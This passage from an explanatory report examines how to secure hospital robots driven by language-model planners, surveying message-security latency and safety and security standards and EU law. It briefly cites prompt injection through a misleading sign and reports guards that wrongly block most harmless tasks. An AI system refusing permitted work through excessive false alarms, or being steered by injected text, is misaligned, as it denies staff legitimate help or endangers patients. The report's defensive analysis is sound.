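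Older small models show a similar loss. In *HELP* (2025), the fastest model tested, which had two billion parameters, planned less well than others. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), the best method with a 30-billion-parameter model completed 42% of simulated tasks overall, but its success rate was no higher than 20% on any of the five longer ones. As a compromise, a server in the hospital can hold a larger model and keep patient data in the building, but the robot still depends on the wireless network.

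If the robot hands over a tablet and the confirmation never reaches the planner, the planner may order the same action again. Yuan and colleagues give each request an ID and record its status so that the software can reject duplicates. If the software can't tell whether an action finished, it blocks further actions while it tries to recover the record. The IDs could also help against an attacker who resends an old command, provided the software authenticates each message. But blocking actions lets anyone who can disrupt the connection keep the robot waiting.

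A robot can stay connected to the network even when its planner runs locally. After the earlier Bluetooth flaw, Unitree said that its robots work offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status (Pandaily, 2025). But Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 was sending sensor and status data to remote servers every 300 seconds without telling the operator. A hospital should check the robot's network traffic before relying on a local planner for privacy.

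A builder could use a hosted planner for ordinary errands and a small local program to bring the robot to a safe state when the connection fails. The local program would need to do far less than a full planner, but the builder would have to test switching between the two after every update.

### What secure messages cost in time

Encrypting and authenticating the messages inside a robot delays them. ROS 2 can do both through an extension called DDS Security. In a test with a million messages, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) found that when the robot used DDS Security together with a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, the average delay was 4.19 times that of unprotected messages.

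That slowdown matters more for some messages than for others. If an unprotected message took 0.1 milliseconds, a protected one would take about 0.42. That is negligible for a planner that takes several seconds to reply, and small compared with the delay some guards add. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that four-legged robots send control messages 100 to 1,000 times a second. At 1,000 a second, 0.42 milliseconds would take up 42% of the time between messages.

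Security adds proportionally more overhead to small, frequent messages. In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026), it added a fixed overhead per message, which was most noticeable at 32 bytes. Protecting several messages as one batch reduced this overhead. Batching suits records of a patient's pulse but not balance control, because the first message in a batch of ten would wait nine milliseconds at 1,000 messages a second.

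Laboratory tests may also underestimate delays. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) warns that tests without realistic traffic miss the irregular delays that occur when security work competes with control software for the same processor, and proposes moving authentication to dedicated hardware. Until that is common, builders should measure the longest message delay on a busy robot as well as the average, since one late command can make a walking robot stumble.

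## Standards and European law: protecting safety functions from attackers and from security measures

Security measures that protect a robot can endanger people near it, for example when encryption delays a motor command or a login delays a stop. Standards bodies and lawmakers have already settled some of these conflicts between security and safety. Their rules protect safety functions from both attackers and badly placed security measures, but most of the technical standards were developed for factories, and few rules specify how much lost work is acceptable.

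### Essential functions come before security measures

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), part 3-3 of the series, states in its introduction that protecting a plant from attackers "should not" put its essential functions, including emergency procedures, at risk. It adds that security measures borrowed from office computing often create this risk.

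The word "should" makes this a recommendation. The binding rule, in clause 4.2, uses "shall" but lets a security measure impair an essential function of a high-availability system if a risk assessment supports it. A factory can therefore accept a measure that sometimes halts production, but no measure may remove a protection if that could get people hurt.

In the American edition of the standard for components, ISA (2018) defines an essential function as one needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. By this definition, a robot's ability to keep working can be as essential as its ability to stop. The limit on the exception ranks stopping above continuing to work, since a risk assessment can justify a late delivery but not a disabled stop button. The wording may still change, because ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European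 amendment, would modify the component standard's clause on essential functions.

Clause 4.2 also forbids locking an account needed for an essential function, even temporarily. Many computer systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can shut out an operator by entering wrong ones. Rockwell Automation's *Security Requirements for IEC 62443-4-2*, a manufacturer's guide, lists preventing the lockout of essential users as a requirement.

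### A worker without a password

Under ISA, a cleaner whose sleeve is caught in a robot's gripper can press the stop button without having an account on the robot. ISA requires components to be able to authenticate people on every interface that people can use, including push buttons, and this requirement alone would put a login on the stop button. But its guidance adds that authentication "should not hamper fast, local emergency actions", and clause 4.2 contains a binding rule that access controls must not prevent a safety function from starting.

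The words "fast", "local" and "emergency" also show where a login is acceptable. A stop command in a phone app used from another building isn't local, so the builder can require a password. Restarting the robot isn't an emergency action, so the builder can reserve it for staff. The rules permit some loss of availability, since a prankster can still press the button and leave the robot stopped until a member of staff arrives.

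Stronger security requirements increase the conflict with safety. IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the attacker a system should withstand, from casual intruders at level 1 to skilled and well-funded ones at level 4. From level 2, a component must be able to identify each person individually. From level 3, it must support multifactor authentication on all human interfaces. A person with a trapped arm could not complete that, so a builder aiming for level 3 has to treat the stop button as an exception and protect it in some other way. A factory can restrict access with a locked room or a guard at the gate, but these measures don't suit a hospital corridor that is open to visitors.

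ISA also describes a "firecall", which gives emergency access to people without the usual privileges, typically through a one-time password, and is reviewed afterwards. A firecall is too slow for stopping a robot, but it could let a nurse open a stopped robot's medicine compartment when the operator is unreachable. The review might discourage the casual overuse that hospitals see with emergency access to patient records.

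### What a stop function must do

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the function to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, and the emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them. The Siemens stop for the Unitree G1 would probably not qualify as an emergency stop by itself, because the humanoid needs power to stay standing. Cutting power can be dangerous for some robots, so a builder may also need a protective stop that leaves the power on.

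Functional-safety standards specify how dependable such a function must be. ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, a to e, each a range of average rates of dangerous failure. ISO 13850 requires at least level c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours on average.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, set level d as the default for safety functions and also required redundancy. The 2025 edition dropped the redundancy requirement. An Analog Devices engineer who sat on the committee explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the members agreed, after years of debate, on a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 258 years of continuous operation. A single channel can now comply if it tests itself often enough.

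### Could a language model be the stop function?

Suppose a planner decides once a minute whether the robot must stop. To stay within the committee's limit, its chance of a dangerous error per decision would have to be below

4.43 × 10⁻⁷ / 60 ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 135 million. In Nakao and Takemoto's patient-room test, the best of 72 models had a violation rate of 6.3%. Those were responses to harmful orders rather than decisions to stop, but the gap is a factor of several million.

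Testing isn't a practical way to show that the rate of dangerous failures is below the limit either. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 6.8 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots working day and night would need nearly eight years to reach that total, and testing would have to start again with each new version of the model.

The hourly limit applies only to random hardware failures. For software faults, functional-safety standards rely on the development process, in which engineers specify what the program must do and show through reviews and tests that it does. They can do this for a rule such as "if the light beam is broken, stop the motors". Nobody can write an equivalent specification for every sentence and scene a planner might have to process, or trace each requirement to particular weights in the model. IEC 61508-3, a general standard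 for safety software, advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at every safety integrity level except the lowest.

With current methods, a planner should therefore stay outside the safety function. It can still request a stop, because an additional request doesn't weaken the certified function, but it must have no way to block or cancel one. This matches the principle of least privilege, under which ISA limits both people and software to the permissions their tasks require. The planner might be allowed to slow the robot but not to release a stop, raise the speed limit or disable the scanner. Those restrictions hold whether a bad request comes from a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake.

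A planner may recognise dangers that no certified sensor can. A laser scanner, for example, can't tell that a bottle within a baby's reach contains medicine. A builder can use the planner's judgement as an extra layer of protection, but can't rely on it to show that the robot meets the required performance level.

### Cybersecurity in the industrial robot standard

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is much more explicit than the 2011 edition. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few. ISO's catalogue page for the standard, *Robotics*, lists new cybersecurity requirements among the main changes. These apply only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety, so they cover an intruder who disables collision detection but probably not one who only copies the camera images.

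Builders now have to carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. ELE Times explains that ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074 for the method, and that IEC TS 63074 in turn relies on IEC 62443. IEC TS 63074 is a 2023 specification on attacks that could impair a machine's safety controls. According to its contents list in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, it covers remote access, wireless links, portable devices and direct physical connections.

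BSI's *Safety of machinery*, an earlier technical report on the subject, gives the example of an attack on a machine's availability that leads someone to bypass a safety function. This could happen if an attacker made a light barrier trip all day and workers covered the sensor to keep working. Needless stops can therefore reduce safety even when each stop is harmless.

ISO 10218 doesn't apply to the hospital robot because it excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and robots that lift or carry people. The builder can use the standard's methods, but complying with it wouldn't show that the robot is safe on a ward. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is closer to this use.

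### Criticism from engineers

Engineers had complained for years about the gap between safety and security standards. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) warned that a machine could pass safety certification and still be open to attack, because safety standards covered failures and foreseeable misuse but generally not deliberate abuse. They added that companies tend to aim for the certificate and that a standard usually takes about ten years to revise.

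Hänninen and colleagues tried a remedy on remote-controlled vehicles for an underground mine. They added possible attackers, networks and maintenance connections to the description of the system, then applied the hazard analysis from IEC 62061, an existing machinery safety standard. This revealed hazards that the usual analysis had missed because their causes weren't failures. But they rated these hazards using the standard's scheme, which includes how often an event is likely to occur, and failure statistics can't provide that figure for a deliberate attack.

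The new ISO 10218 addresses part of their criticism, although the revision took fourteen years. The Analog Devices engineer writes in ELE Times that experts still disagree about whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity. The engineer wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443 but considers the result good, and reports that the committee is preparing further guidance. The engineer is also unsure whether the 2025 edition already needs updating for the EU's new Machinery Regulation, and this doubt supports the complaint about slow revision.

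The engineer also objected to the redundancy rule, arguing that in complex technology, design faults are a bigger concern than random hardware failures. Two channels running the same program would indeed be open to common-cause failure, but channels of different design would give more protection. A builder who uses the new freedom to remove one channel should therefore check what an attacker could do to the one that remains.

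### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the original text. Unlike ISO 10218, the regulation covers service robots, including a ward robot that only carries supplies.

Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data critical for safety and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to show which safety software is installed and must record changes to it. These duties serve reliability as well as security because they cover accidental corruption too.

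They are another reason to keep a hosted planner out of the safety function. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders can't verify which model a supplier is running, so the robot's maker could hardly guarantee what safety software was installed.

The section on control systems requires them, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This rule could cover a visitor who uses a misleading sign to steer a robot into a patient, because prompt injection is now a well-known attack. It may not cover a thief who redirects a medicine package, since nobody near the machine is in danger. How skilled and well equipped a "foreseeable" attacker would be is left to the risk assessment.

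The regulation also requires that the control system of an autonomous machine with "self-evolving behaviour" not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether this covers a planner whose weights never change after sale. A builder who assumes it does could enforce the limit with a fixed list of rooms and a signed mission like AuthGuard-R's. Machine-learning systems with such behaviour also need an assessment by an outside body if they perform a safety function, so a planner outside the safety function avoids this requirement.

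The regulation requires the emergency stop to work independently of the operating mode and to stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It makes no exception for unauthorised users, so a designer's belief that a needless stop by a stranger is more likely than a real emergency does not justify locking the button.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products with software and a data connection. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Laflamme's demonstration on the G1 wouldn't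 by itself trigger this duty, because a researcher showing that a flaw exists doesn't establish that attackers are exploiting it.

From December 2027, makers must fix flaws in new products without delay and provide free security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Where technically feasible, they must also separate security updates from new features, so a hospital has less changed software to retest after a security fix.

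The act favours automatic updates where suitable, with a way to switch them off or postpone them. According to its recitals, users may not expect automatic updates in industrial settings, where an update could interfere with operations. A hospital can therefore test an update before installing it, but the act doesn't specify how long the hospital may reasonably leave a known flaw unpatched during testing.

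The maker's duties for a planner in the cloud depend partly on who developed it. The act treats remote processing as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the maker designed it or had it designed under its responsibility. This covers a planner that the robot's maker developed and runs on its own servers. It may not cover a general model rented from another company, although the maker must still take care that outside components don't compromise the robot's security.

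### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

Under the original AI Act, an AI system used as a safety component of a machine was "high-risk" if the machine needed an outside assessment. The system's maker would have had to meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make a model err. Machinery makers complained that two laws would regulate the same risks.

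EU lawmakers largely accepted this complaint in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026. The amendment stopped the high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery and allowed the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

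Robot makers now have one main law to follow for physical safety, the Machinery Regulation. But it refers only to malicious attempts in general, whereas the AI Act explicitly named attacks on a model's inputs. Until the Commission adds something more specific, each maker has to decide how thoroughly to test a planner against such attacks.

### One ward robot under all these rules

A company might start selling a hospital delivery robot in the EU in 2028, with a hosted planner, a scanner that can stop the wheels and a red button on its body. IEC 62443 and ISO 13850 are voluntary, but following them would give the company useful evidence that it has met the legal requirements.

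| Question | What the rules settle | What the designer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it? | Anyone who can reach the button, without a login | Whether a spoken warning also stops it |
| Who may restart it? | Releasing the button must not restart it | Whether restarting requires a staff login |
| What may the planner do? | It must not override an emergency stop | How much weight its own requests to stop receive |
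| Which attacks must it withstand? | Foreseeable ones that could create a hazard | Which attacks are foreseeable, and how to test for them |
| When must the maker fix a flaw? | Without delay, during the support period | How much safety testing comes first |
| How many harmless orders may a guard block? | No numerical limit | The acceptable false alarm rate |

The last row leaves much unresolved. RoboSafe stopped 91% of harmless tasks in the six-guard comparison, but a robot using it could still comply with all these rules if every stop was safe. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect the availability of essential functions, but chiefly against attacks and other incidents, and it sets no numerical target for availability. IEC TR 63069, which SIST (2020) publishes in Slovenia, has a section on analysing trade-offs between safety and security, but as a technical report it only offers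 guidance.

The designer can set the guard's maximum false alarm rate from the number of wrongly blocked orders the ward will tolerate. If the robot receives twenty harmless orders a day and staff accept one wrongly blocked order a week, the rate must be at most 1/140, or about 0.7%. The lowest rate in the six-guard comparison was 2.7%. To show with 95% confidence that a new guard meets the target, the designer would need about 420 harmless test orders without a false alarm.

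Staff who face many false alarms may switch the guard off. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and disabling a guard that often raises false alarms is easy to foresee. The risk assessment should therefore include the false alarm rate, even though no rule sets a limit for it.
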